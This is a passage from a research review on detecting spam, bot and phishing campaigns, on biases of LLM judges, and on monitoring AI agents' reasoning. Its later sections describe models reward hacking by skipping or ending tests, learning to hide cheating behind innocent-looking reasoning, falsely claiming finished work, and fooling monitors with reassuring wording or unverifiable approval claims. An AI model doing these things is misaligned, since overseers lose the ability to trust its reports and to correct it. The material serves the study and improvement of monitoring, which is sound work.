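Most of these costs rise with the number of accounts, whereas a language model can reword a million messages for very little each. Behavioural evidence should therefore work best against campaigns that need to send many messages. A criminal who hopes to steal a large sum from one company can easily justify the cost of one stolen mailbox.

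Authentication can show that a message from a bank's domain came from a computer the bank authorized, but not that a given domain belongs to a bank. Someone who registers a domain with a name similar to the bank's can authenticate every message sent from it.

Senders can also rely on another company's reputation instead of building their own. TechRadar's *How scammers use "scraped New York Times content" to trick security scanners* describes a phishing network, uncovered by the research firm Comparitech, of 12,704 servers in 55 countries. Its emails contained Google Cloud links, which made them look safer than they were. A filter that treats every link to a Google domain as safe helps anyone who can create such a link.

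### How much reputation adds to a text filter

Even genuine reputation evidence may add little to a filter that already analyses the text. In *Reddit Community Signals as a Supplementary Domain-Reputation Feature in Spam Classification*, Salcedo and Edu (2026) tested whether Reddit discussions could help a filter judge the sender's domain. Their features recorded whether anyone had discussed the domain and how often the discussion included words such as "scam" or "trust". These and some other additions raised the accuracy of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, from 97.40% to 97.94%.

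On the 1,117 test emails, this means 23 errors instead of 29. Four of the six corrections came from an earlier step that added scores for urgent wording and requests for action, so the Reddit features account for only two. The whole improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79). A logistic regression filter got significantly worse with the same additions, making 45 errors instead of 24.

This was a difficult test for reputation because the original filter made few errors and about 70% of the emails came from domains with no Reddit discussion. The emails also date from the early 2000s, years before the discussions. Reddit discussion is a poor substitute for the records that a large mail provider keeps on each domain, so the result shows little about how well those records work.

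Judging by the same emails, a sender's history can be more informative. Spam made up 44.0% of the mail from rare domains but only 10.4% of the mail from domains that appeared at least ten times. But rarity alone would be a bad reason to block a message, since 56% of the mail from rare domains was legitimate.

### Account history as evidence of automation

Katyal makes the strongest claim for account history as evidence on social media. The account-history classifier used 24 features, such as age, follower counts, posts per day and how much of the profile the owner had filled in. The text classifier used 12 simple measurements of the profile description and one post. Katyal cross-validated both, testing them only on accounts they had not trained on. Over all 2,432 accounts, the AUC was 0.977 for history and 0.830 for text.

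Rewriting the bots' posts could hurt only the text classifier, because none of the history features uses the text of a post. This leaves open whether the history features were really so much better than the text classifier before the rewriting.

The comparison favored account history because the text classifier used only one post, while an account's age, followers and posting rate summarize years of activity. A text classifier that pooled evidence from many posts, or that used vocabulary and meaning, would probably have done better than 0.830.

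The humans in the data were also unusually prominent. Twitter had verified 46% of them but only 1% of the bots, at a time when users could not buy a badge. On a logarithmic average, the humans had about 9,800 followers and the bots about 175. The human accounts were 6.6 years old on average, and the bots 3.9.

When Katyal removed the badge and the other profile-completeness features, the AUC fell only from 0.981 to 0.980, so the badge itself doesn't explain the result. But Katyal kept follower counts, which also separate well-known people from everyone else. A classifier trained on these accounts might well mistake an ordinary newcomer for a bot.

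Reviewers labelled accounts as bots by looking at their profiles, so they probably relied on some of the same evidence as the history classifier, such as follower counts and empty profile fields. The classifier may partly have learned the reviewers' rules of thumb.

Adding text to Katyal's history classifier improved it slightly, cutting the false positives among the 730 test accounts from 14 to 9 and the missed bots from 37 to 32. Katyal also calls the two classifiers statistically indistinguishable, but the paper's own test contradicts this (p = 0.008). When Katyal replaced the bots' text features with values drawn from human accounts, the combined classifier's AUC fell to 0.978, just below the 0.981 for history alone. So in this test, an operator would have lost very little by keeping the text as secondary evidence.

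### Follower networks and bots that use language models

Graph-based detectors also use the links between accounts. They combine each account's features with those of the accounts it is connected to, so an account can look suspicious because its neighbors do. Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, built a detector that combines such a graph with an account's profile, text and activity statistics. They compared it with other detectors on three collections of accounts, including a text classifier built on the language model RoBERTa. The AUCs were:

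| Collection | Text classifier | All evidence combined |
|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 0.789 | 0.933 |
| MGStBot-large | 0.899 | 0.962 |
| TwiBot-22 | 0.747 | 0.781 |

Behavioral evidence can be weak even when rewording posts doesn't affect it. Evidence other than text helped a great deal on TwiBot-20 but not much on TwiBot-22. When Qian and colleagues tested the four parts of their detector separately on TwiBot-22, the text part had the highest AUC, closely followed by the graph part. Even with all the evidence combined, the detector ranked a random human as more bot-like than a random bot about 22% of the time.

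They also tested camouflage directly by replacing the bots' text with matching human-written text in a balanced set of selected accounts. The text part of the detector performed much worse, while the graph part and the combined detector remained stable. The graph part normally takes text as one of its inputs. If it also received the replacement text, its stability is a real finding, unlike that of Katyal's history features.

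The test was severe for the text classifier because the bots' new text was written by humans, but it was easier for the graph because the bots kept their old connections. The TwiBot collections also date from 2020 and 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, so they can't show how operators behave now that a language model can run an account as well as write its posts.

*Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which graph-based detectors lost accuracy when language-model bots also imitated the follower networks of real people. However, the detectors had been trained only on older Twitter accounts and might have done better after training on the new bots. The simulated bots also didn't have to persuade real people to follow them, which is probably the hardest part of the imitation. The study shows that a follower network can be faked in principle,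 but not how hard it would be to do so on a real platform.

### Finding groups of accounts

Faking one account is much easier than making a hundred accounts look unrelated. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Mathur, Liu and colleagues) describes a 2026 Google system that uses this difference to look for groups of video channels that mass-produce AI-generated spam.

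One component groups accounts that probably have the same controller, based on how they interact with the platform's software, when they are active and other signals that Google keeps secret. The other component scores their content. A model first summarises each channel's videos from the images, sound and transcripts. It also uses how fast the channel uploads and how soon it began, so the content component relies partly on behaviour. A language model then classifies the channel from these summaries.

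A group becomes a candidate for removal if its accounts appear closely related and its channels contain similar synthetic material. The system decides clear cases automatically and sends ambiguous ones to human reviewers. Google can adapt the language model to new kinds of spam by training a small set of additional parameters, which is faster than retraining the whole model.

This approach helps where simple matching fails. If a language model writes a different script for every channel, no two videos are the same, but the channels may still share equipment or a schedule. Once the monitor has linked the channels, it can also pool weak evidence from all their videos. *The Synthetic Gap*, on a companion system from Google, describes the same situation, in which the videos are too different to match but the people behind them behave similarly. That system uses separate AI agents to examine the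 relations between channels, their behaviour and their content.

The published accuracy figures mostly concern the content component. For stories read by a synthetic voice, 95% of the violations it flagged automatically were real, and it found 83% of all violations. For AI-generated sexual material, 95% of its flags were also correct, but it found only 68% of violations. Its approvals were less reliable in some categories. Of the shock and gore videos it would have approved, 28% should not have passed. Mathur and colleagues don't report how often the grouping component links unrelated accounts, or how much worse the system would do without it.

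They report an overturn rate below 1%, which is encouraging, but if decisions are overturned only on appeal, the figure leaves out owners who never appealed. Outsiders can't check the result because Google doesn't disclose its most important signals. This secrecy is understandable, since spammers who knew the signals could try to avoid them.

Google's accounts of the system also differ on how far it has been used. An abstract by Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) describes a deployed system that terminated 50,000 groups containing 130,000 channels in six months. Another abstract under the same title, by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), describes a system for sorting cases and reports a false positive rate below 0.05% in an evaluation with 16,250 candidate channels a week. If the first abstract's figures are right, the average group had only 2.6 channels, so most groups must have been pairs or trios.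 This limits how much evidence the system could gain by pooling data from the channels in a group.

Outlook Respawn's *Google AI Spam System Terminated 130K Channels in Six Months* (2026) raises a concern about legitimate businesses that run several channels. A publisher with a channel in each of ten languages might use the same office, upload schedule and synthetic voice for all of them. Mathur and colleagues argue that looking for groups protects individual creators who are experimenting with AI, but it would not protect this publisher, who would depend on the content component to recognize the videos as harmless.

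### Bought accounts, stolen accounts and perfect manners

An account's history is poor evidence about its present user if someone else built that history. Katyal acknowledges that patient operators can also let their own bots age before using them. For stolen or purchased accounts, Katyal suggests looking for sudden changes. An account that posted quietly about a hobby for six years and then sent coordinated political messages for six weeks would be suspicious, even if its age and follower count looked normal. The study did not test this idea, and a buyer could weaken the evidence by changing the account's habits slowly.

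*Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells* (The Hacker News, 2026) sets out a broader argument that the email security company Proofpoint made in October 2026. Attackers once reused templates and equipment because preparing each message took time, and filters came to recognize the resulting patterns. Generative AI removes much of that work. Proofpoint concludes that filters should focus less on whether a message is unusual and more on its purpose.

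One attacker contacted more than 30 real estate agents at one company, writing to each from a different real mailbox, about a different property and in different words. The questions were ordinary ones about prices and viewings, and every conversation ended with an invitation to a video meeting. In one invitation, the link began at a genuine Google address and then redirected the agent to an unrelated site. The filters had no earlier mail from these senders to compare, and no repeated text to match.

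This is good evidence that a filter can't rely on sender history for a first contact, but weaker evidence that AI has erased behavioural signals in general. Most of the changes The Hacker News lists, such as fluent language, a convincing persona and a new message for each recipient, concern the text. A language model can write 30 inquiries in seconds, but the attacker still needed the mailboxes.

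The attack also left behavioral evidence. One inquiry arrived at 2:58 a.m., and the invitation followed 13 minutes later. Any filter that followed the link to its destination could have detected the redirect. Most importantly, more than 30 strangers approached one company and steered its agents toward the same action. A monitor would miss this pattern if it judged each conversation separately, but could find it by comparing conversations across the company, much as Google's system looks for related channels.

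Proofpoint's alternative also has a weakness, because judging what a message is trying to achieve still requires reading its text, and real estate agents receive many honest requests for a call. The article gives no detection rates for filters that look for intent, or for behavioral filters before and after the spread of generative AI. It cites FBI figures, including about $3.05 billion in reported losses from business email compromise in 2025, but these don't show why filters failed to prevent the losses.

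Proofpoint also has a commercial interest in the argument, because it sells a language model that looks for intent in email. Yet it still promotes behavior as a useful signal. A Proofpoint brochure (2026) advertises a "Relationship Graph" that detects changes in how people communicate, and the company's *Traditional security can't close the AI exposure gap* promotes "intent and behavior signals" together. Proofpoint's argument is much stronger against filters that use behavior alone, especially at businesses that depend on hearing from strangers. A real estate agency, for example, can't treat every first-time sender as suspicious, because most of its new customers have never written to it before.

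## How wording sways a language model that acts as judge

A filter that judges messages by their purpose, as Proofpoint recommends, has to infer the purpose from the text. A language model can often do this when a word counter can't. But fluency, familiar phrasing and claims of authority can also affect a model's verdicts, and these influences seldom appear in its written explanations. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which models chose the better of two texts, so applying it to monitors requires some extrapolation.

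### From instructions to a score

An LLM judge receives written instructions followed by the material to assess. For example, in *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) told the model that it was an expert evaluator, showed it a question with two answers, and asked for the number of the better answer and a brief reason. A monitor's instructions would instead describe what counts as harmful and ask whether to flag a single item.

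The probabilities that the model assigns to its possible replies can provide a finer score than the bare verdict. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, computed the score for answer A as

$$\text{score}_A=\frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)}$$

where $p(A)$ and $p(B)$ are the probabilities that the model names A or B as the winner. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, with the rest on a tie, the score is 0.75. A monitor could compute the same ratio for "suspicious" and "harmless" and compare it with a threshold.

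Suppose an email asks an accounts clerk to change a supplier's bank details and skip the usual confirmation call. Every word is common in office mail, so a naive Bayes filter, which gives each word the same weight in any context, may miss the problem. A language model interprets words in combination and has learned how offices work, so it can detect that the request removes the check that would expose a fraud. But because it uses the whole text, its judgment can also be affected by parts that have nothing to do with the request.

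### Familiar and eloquent text

Wataoka and colleagues began with self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own answers too highly. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other answer, it agreed 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models in the study. For three models, the difference was slightly negative.

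To look for a cause of self-preference, they grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the models' choices with people's. They couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they used open models. Most of these models favored the less surprising answer more strongly than people did, whether or not they had written it, but two older ones did not. Self-preference may therefore be a preference for familiar text. If so, it should also benefit generic text, which is usually easy to predict.

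Some of the apparent self-preference is probably not bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, point out that a model may score its own answers higher because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* adds that a model may choose badly on questions it can't answer, whoever wrote the answers. With a correction for this, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, although those examples accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

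Perplexity also leaves much of a judge's behavior unexplained. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between answers in different languages and told them to disregard the language. In the judge they examined most closely, preference correlated with perplexity difference at only about -0.3 to -0.4, so perplexity alone explained roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same perplexity difference, an English answer did better against a Chinese answer than against another English one. Language explained the most additional variation for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. However, the perplexity measurements were noisy, so perplexity may matter more than these results suggest.

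Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested eloquence more directly. They had GPT-4 answer 40 questions, with deliberate factual errors in some answers and a language learner's mistakes in others. Models and people then compared the answers in pairs. Wu and Aji used the results to give each kind of answer an Elo rating, as in chess, where a lead of 90 points implies winning about 63% of the time.

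| Judge | Fluent, several major factual errors | Correct, grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 861 | 771 |
| Claude 1 | 979 | 904 |
| Crowd workers | 1025 | 1015 |
| Expert annotators | 892 | 1108 |

One of the fluent answers recommended ten cups of coffee a day as a remedy for stress. Both models still rated fluent answers with factual errors above correct answers with bad grammar, while the experts strongly preferred the correct ones. GPT-4's ratings reflected the factual errors, since it gave fluent and correct answers a rating of 1482, but it penalized bad grammar more.

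These models are old, but some newer ones have the same weakness. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, produced 15 versions of each of 600 research ideas. Some versions were plain but kept the substance, and others were persuasive but hollow. Across four general-purpose judges, the plain, substantive version won only 55% of the time, though ties counted as losses, so a judge scoring at random would have reached less than 50%. The judges also differed widely. Qwen3.5-4B scored the substantive version higher 90% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so only 12% of the time.

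### Labels that change verdicts but not explanations

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and colleagues attached false labels to answers, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labeled as written by an expert and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned a label in any of its explanations, citing qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

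A larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), covered six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Verdicts changed by an average of about 18 percentage points on factual questions and 23 on creative writing. The judges mentioned the labels in about 10% of their explanations on factual questions and 2% on creative writing. Neither gender nor ethnicity labels had a consistent effect.

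The averages conceal some odd combinations. These are results from the factual questions:

| Judge | Label | Change in verdicts (points) | Explanations mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | 30 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Date | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | 3 | 46% |

The ethnicity label appeared in nearly half of Qwen3-235B's explanations, although it barely affected the model's choices. The date never appeared in Llama 3's explanations, although it strongly affected that model's choices. Each figure comes from 100 pairs of answers, so chance could explain a change of a few points but not one of 30 or more.

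The judge had no way to check labels such as a date or an expert's name, and anyone reading the explanation of its decision would usually not learn that the labels had mattered. Such labels may be relevant, since a person who believed them might reasonably trust a scientific explanation from 2025 over one from 1950.

In both experiments, the instructions asked for the verdict first and the reason second. When a model replies in that order, the written reason can't have influenced the verdict. Asking for the reason first makes that influence possible, but the model can still leave out something that affected both the reason and the verdict.

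A judge's explanation is therefore poor evidence of why it reached its verdict. "Answer 1 is clearer" could be the real reason, or a plausible reason given for a choice that depended on the date. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change the label and see whether the verdict changes. An operator who only reads a monitor's explanations could find a sensible reason for every approval, including those caused by an unsupported assurance in the text.

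### From judging quality to judging suspicion

A monitor judges whether a text or action is suspicious, not whether it is well written. A preference for fluent answers may make a monitor more lenient toward fluent text, but this is an inference that these experiments did not measure.

The unreliability of explanations probably carries over best to monitors, because it doesn't seem specific to judgments of quality. Susceptibility to unverified claims probably carries over too. An AI agent's statement that the user has approved a deletion resembles the false "expert" label, except that real approval would matter even more than real expertise.

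The preference for fluent, familiar wording is less certain to carry over to monitors and might even reverse, since a monitor could treat unusual polish as a warning sign. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on machine-written phishing than on ordinary phishing, while GPT-4o did worse on the machine-written kind. Comparing two texts may also exaggerate the effect of style, because style can decide between answers of similar quality. A monitor usually judges one item at a time, and strong evidence of harm may outweigh any effect of the wording.

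Studies of safety judges, which decide whether a model's reply is harmful, come closer to monitoring. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, used a model to rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies in three neutral styles, without trying to deceive the judges. People who labeled the rewritten replies agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, but the four judges were less consistent. In one style, a judge from the HarmBench project missed 36% of the harmful replies, up from 12%, while LLaMA Guard 3 missed 2%, down from 4%. Another style made all four judges slightly more accurate.

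Part of this was a general shift toward "safe" verdicts. A third judge, WildGuard, missed 12% of harmful replies, up from 2%, but wrongly flagged 6% of harmless ones, down from 12%. A lower threshold for flagging replies might undo much of that shift. The HarmBench judge's false positive rate also fell, from 22% to 14%, but by much less than its miss rate rose, so it seems to have become worse at telling harmful replies from harmless ones.

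More recent judges may be less sensitive to tone. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) changed the tone of the text surrounding a reply but left the reply itself intact. Most judges' verdicts barely changed, and on average, changes of tone alone reversed at most about 2% of any language model's correct verdicts.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that LLM judges were more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Bad financial advice can look much like good advice, so this is roughly the result we would expect if camouflage worked on these judges. They also found that linguistic style can affect how consistent the verdicts are.

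Wording may sway a judge partly because safe replies tend to have a recognizable style. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) notes that models commonly apologize when they refuse an unsafe request, and that safe replies about misinformation often cite sources. A judge could learn to associate apologies and citations with safety, even though neither makes a harmful reply harmless. Similarly, a monitor could learn to associate the tone of maintenance reports with routine maintenance.

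But even these studies mostly concern harm in the text itself. A judge that can recognize dangerous instructions in any style might still approve a camouflaged message whose harm may lie in a link or a command.

### Testing a monitor with paired wording

An operator could measure how wording affects a monitor's suspicion scores by having it score each agent action twice, once with a plain description and once with a more reassuring one. The test would need to include both harmful and harmless actions. If the tool calls and everything else stay the same, any systematic difference between the paired scores comes from the wording.

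*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applied the same logic to human annotators and found that their ratings of harm changed when the same request was reworded. The labels in a test of monitors should therefore be based on what each action did, not on raters' impressions of the descriptions.

The test should also include repeated runs on identical input, because a model can change its verdict without any change in wording. Zhou, Ye and colleagues found that one judge's verdicts differed between identical runs on 4.8% of replies, a larger share than changed with any of their edits to the surrounding text.

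Someone also has to check that the two descriptions mean the same thing. People examined 320 of the pairs that Ji and colleagues had generated and found that 93.1% preserved the scientific content, so about one in fifteen did not. "I removed the old files" and "I tidied up the old files" describe the same action, but "I removed the old files, as the user asked" adds a factual claim, so it belongs in a separate test of how the monitor handles claims it can't verify.

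Finally, the harmless actions need both kinds of description too. Suppose a monitor's suspicion scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 2 for harmful actions and 0 for harmless ones. The monitor flags any action that scores above 1.5, and reassuring wording lowers every score by 1.

| Actions with reassuring wording | AUC | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged |
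|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 69% | 7% |
| All | 0.92 | 31% | 0.6% |
| Harmful only | 0.76 | 31% | 7% |

If every description is reassuring, the AUC stays the same, and lowering the threshold to 0.5 restores the original rates. If only the harmful actions have reassuring descriptions, no threshold can restore those rates. An agent that writes all its reports in the same smooth style would be closer to the second row than the third. In a real test, reassuring wording might also lower the scores of harmful actions more than those of harmless ones, and the AUC would then fall even if every description were reassuring.

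### Asking for evidence before a score

When Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 about accuracy, helpfulness and language in three independent queries, it reversed its earlier ranking. The correct but ungrammatical answers scored 1018 on accuracy, and the fluent answers with major errors scored 794. A monitor could similarly ask what a message requests, or what an action would cause, before asking how suspicious it is.

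Warning a judge about style seems to do less. When Ji and colleagues told judges to consider the influence of style before scoring, the substantive ideas' average win rate rose only from 55% to 57%. The warning raised the rate from 57% to 77% with Qwen3.5-27B as judge, but lowered it from 90% to 77% with the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. A separately trained model that identified each text's style and told the judge raised the average to 90%. That model had trained on pairs of ideas and style variants, so it might do worse on kinds of rewriting it had not seen.

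Narrowing the question can work better. Zhou, Ye and colleagues gave one model a grading prompt that asked only about usable harmful content and told it to ignore tone and framing. This cut the largest effect they had found in that model from 19.9% of correct verdicts to 1.7%. The original prompt had also told the model to grade content, so that instruction alone was not enough.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested a stricter procedure on five small open models that compared summaries of documents. The judge first had to quote evidence for each of four criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. It then scored the summaries using only that evidence, and then ranked them. In one test, the judges gave a verdict after seeing false labels for the kind of system that had written each summary, and then saw the true labels. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed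 it 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for judges that used the evidence-first procedure.

A list of criteria without the fixed notes hardly reduced these reversals, and it made the judges easier to sway with a confident tone. Making one summary sound more assertive shifted 4% to 11% of direct verdicts in its favor, compared with 8% to 14% with the list and at most 2% with the evidence-first procedure. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that a criterion such as fluency lets the judge reward assertive writing. If so, a monitor's list of criteria should probably leave out professionalism and clarity.

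The improvement may be smaller for a monitor. Most of these tests used two paraphrases of the same summary, and the evidence-first judges called such pairs a tie 82% to 94% of the time, whereas the direct judges almost never did. Some of the evidence-first judges' stability may come from calling ties, which a monitor can't do when it has to allow or block a single action. The study also reports no confidence intervals and includes no harmful messages. Quoting evidence could still help a monitor notice an unusual request, but a message with the same wording as an honest one will produce the same quotations.

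## When an AI agent's reasoning reads as ordinary: what monitors catch and miss

An AI agent often writes out its reasoning before it acts, so a monitor can check both the reasoning and the actions. In most published tests, monitors that read the reasoning catch far more misconduct than monitors that see only the actions, because models tend to write plainly about what they plan to do. The advantage shrinks when training has discouraged models from writing so openly, or when a model can misbehave without having to reason about it, because the reasoning then reads like that of a model doing honest work.

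### Monitoring a model while it learned to cheat

The comparison comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). The team monitored one of OpenAI's most advanced models while the company trained it on coding tasks with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The model earned its reward by passing unit tests, which are automatic checks that code works.

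The model found two ways to pass without doing the work. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the program skip tests. Exploiting a flawed reward in this way is called reward hacking. Both monitors were GPT-4o instructed to look for reward hacking, but only one received the model's reasoning.

| | Actions and outputs only | Reasoning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Early exits caught | 40% | 93% |
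| Skipped tests caught | 80% | 97% |
| Both hacks together | 60% | 95% |
| Precision | 81% | 77% |

The precision figures are probably too low, because they count a flag as wrong if it concerned any other kind of cheating.

Baker and colleagues later identified the two hacks with a simple text search, so the actions contained enough evidence for someone who knew what to look for. GPT-4o often missed that evidence when it couldn't see the agent's reasoning, where the agent tended to state its plan. In one case, the agent wrote that a real solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" a checking function to always report success.

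Reading an agent's reasoning seems most useful for catching misconduct that nobody has anticipated. The monitor detected the skipped tests before the researchers did, although both detected the early exits at about the same time.

### Thirteen evaluations of monitorability

Two hacks in one training run are limited evidence for a general claim. Guan, Wang and colleagues built 13 evaluations of three kinds for *Monitoring Monitorability*, the December 2025 paper behind OpenAI's post on the subject.

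Six of the evaluations are intervention evaluations. They edit a prompt, measure whether the model's answers change, and test whether a monitor can tell that the edit influenced the model. For example, one adds a patient's own diagnosis to a set of medical notes. Two process evaluations use math and physics problems with only a few known solutions, and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the reasoning. The other five are outcome-property evaluations, in which the result itself reveals misconduct. If a model passes tests that no honest solution could pass, it must have cheated, and the monitor should notice.

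The score for a monitor is

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the true positive rate and TNR, the true negative rate, is 1 minus the false positive rate. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

Guan and colleagues chose g-mean² because models misbehave at different rates, which distorts some other scores. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of bad actions and 99% of good ones. If half of all actions are bad, its F1 score is 0.99. If one in a hundred is bad, its F1 score falls to about 0.66, even though the monitor is just as good at distinguishing bad actions from good ones. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

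The intervention evaluations need an adjustment, because a model might have given the same answer anyway. Take a question with four options and a hint that points to one of them. Without the hint, the model guesses and picks that option 25% of the time. With it, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the option 85% of the time. The share of these answers that must be due to the hint is at least

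$$\frac{0.85-0.25}{0.85}\approx 0.71$$

A monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least 71% of the answers. But the model followed the hint in 94% of them, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get full marks. The scores on these evaluations are therefore somewhat inflated.

As a monitor, GPT-5 Thinking did much better when it read only the reasoning than when it read only the actions and final answers. It did best when it read all of them. Longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor, so operators can run a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model may be slightly less capable and needs more computation for each task, a tradeoff Guan and colleagues call a "monitorability tax."

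These results complicate the idea that behavior is better evidence than words. An agent's action can be ambiguous even when the monitor sees all of it. An edit to a test file might repair a faulty test or disable a valid one, and reading the agent's reasoning may be the quickest way to find out which.

Anthropic's monitor, by contrast, did worse on overeager actions when it could also read the agent's prose and the tools' outputs. The kind of misconduct may explain the difference. A model that is cheating on a test often writes that it is getting around the test, whereas an overeager agent often writes a reasonable-sounding justification. The comparisons also differ in what they remove, because the "actions" in OpenAI's tests include the agent's final answer, which is prose and can mislead a monitor. Guan and colleagues found a few cases in OpenAI's training runs where text in the final answer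 fooled their monitors. The text seemed designed to impress the model that graded the answers.

The clearest misses came from tasks that a model could not complete because its tools failed or essential information was missing. The model could deceive the user just by claiming that it had finished. This required no planning, and its reasoning might contain only a remark that it would now summarize its work. In the other four outcome-property evaluations, the only misses Guan and colleagues found seemed to be labeling errors.

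Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, was a partial exception to the main result. It was relatively easy to monitor from its actions but had the least informative reasoning of the models tested. However, all the monitors were OpenAI models and may have been better at interpreting reasoning from models like themselves.

### Problems with the evaluations

Attempts to reuse the evaluations have exposed several weaknesses. One is that some of the "impossible" coding tasks can be solved. They are considered impossible because they require a solution much shorter than a reference solution, but the reference may be far longer than necessary. On one task with a limit of 96 characters, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct solution in 93. The evaluation would label this solution as cheating and penalize a monitor that correctly found no cheating.

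Other cases are arguable. When a limit was absurdly short, the same model sometimes treated it as a typo and edited the tests to allow more. Counting only the clear cases of cheating raised the monitor's score by about 17 percentage points on tasks with length limits, with no change to the monitor itself.

The intervention evaluations can only use questions on which the intervention changes the model's answers. With three small DeepSeek models, on average only 3% to 5% of 500 math questions qualified. The qualifying questions also differed between models, so two models with the same score may have been tested on quite different sets.

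It is also unclear how much the intervention and process evaluations show about catching misconduct. They measure how fully a model writes down its steps and the influences on its answer. Only the five outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can detect something harmful, and these are the hardest to label correctly.

### How training can make reasoning look innocent

If a monitor can find cheating in a model's reasoning, a developer might want to penalize the model whenever the monitor flags something. Baker and colleagues tested this on a less advanced model that could edit the unit tests, although its instructions forbade it. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. This measure doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning.

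Without a penalty, the model cheated more as training went on, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught nearly all of the cheating. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward helped at first, as the model became more capable without cheating more than it would have otherwise. But with further training, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continued to cheat.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point and a flag from the monitor costs 1 point.

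| What the model does | Passes the tests | Flagged | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 20% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 100% | 95% | 0.05 |
| Cheats and writes ordinary reasoning | 100% | 10% | 0.90 |

Early in training, the model nearly always writes about cheating when it cheats, so the penalty makes honest work the better option. But if it ever cheats without mentioning it, the reward strongly reinforces silent cheating. Without the penalty, open and silent cheating would both earn 1 point, so training would not favor the silent kind.

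The same thing can happen by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly reached the model's written reasoning. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

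The 61% fall overstates how much less open the model became, because it counts terms rather than hacks. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. If the number of hacks grew in line with the 26%, the number it discussed openly fell by only about 10%, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. A developer who tracked only the terms would have concluded that the model was cheating less.

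This was a small run and not part of any production model. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking in it stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the difference. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A penalty doesn't always produce innocent-looking text. Guan and colleagues trained a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini to make its later actions hard to predict from its reasoning. The reasoning became much shorter and eventually consisted of filler such as the single word "Weasel". Monitorability dropped sharply, but anyone reading this reasoning would know that something was wrong. In a second run, they penalized the model for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Monitorability fell in only one of the 13 evaluations, and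 only slightly, perhaps because the topics seldom came up during training.

Developers can check for the first kind of damage fairly easily. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade reasoning for legibility (whether a person could follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer). Five 2025 models scored between 95% and nearly 100% on both scales when they answered hard questions correctly.

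Filler would score badly on both legibility and coverage, but the harmless-looking reasoning in Baker and colleagues' experiment would probably be perfectly legible. Its coverage would fall only if the model had left out steps that the cheating required, and disabling a test takes very few steps. Emmons and colleagues present their measure as a check on how models reason by default, not as a test of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

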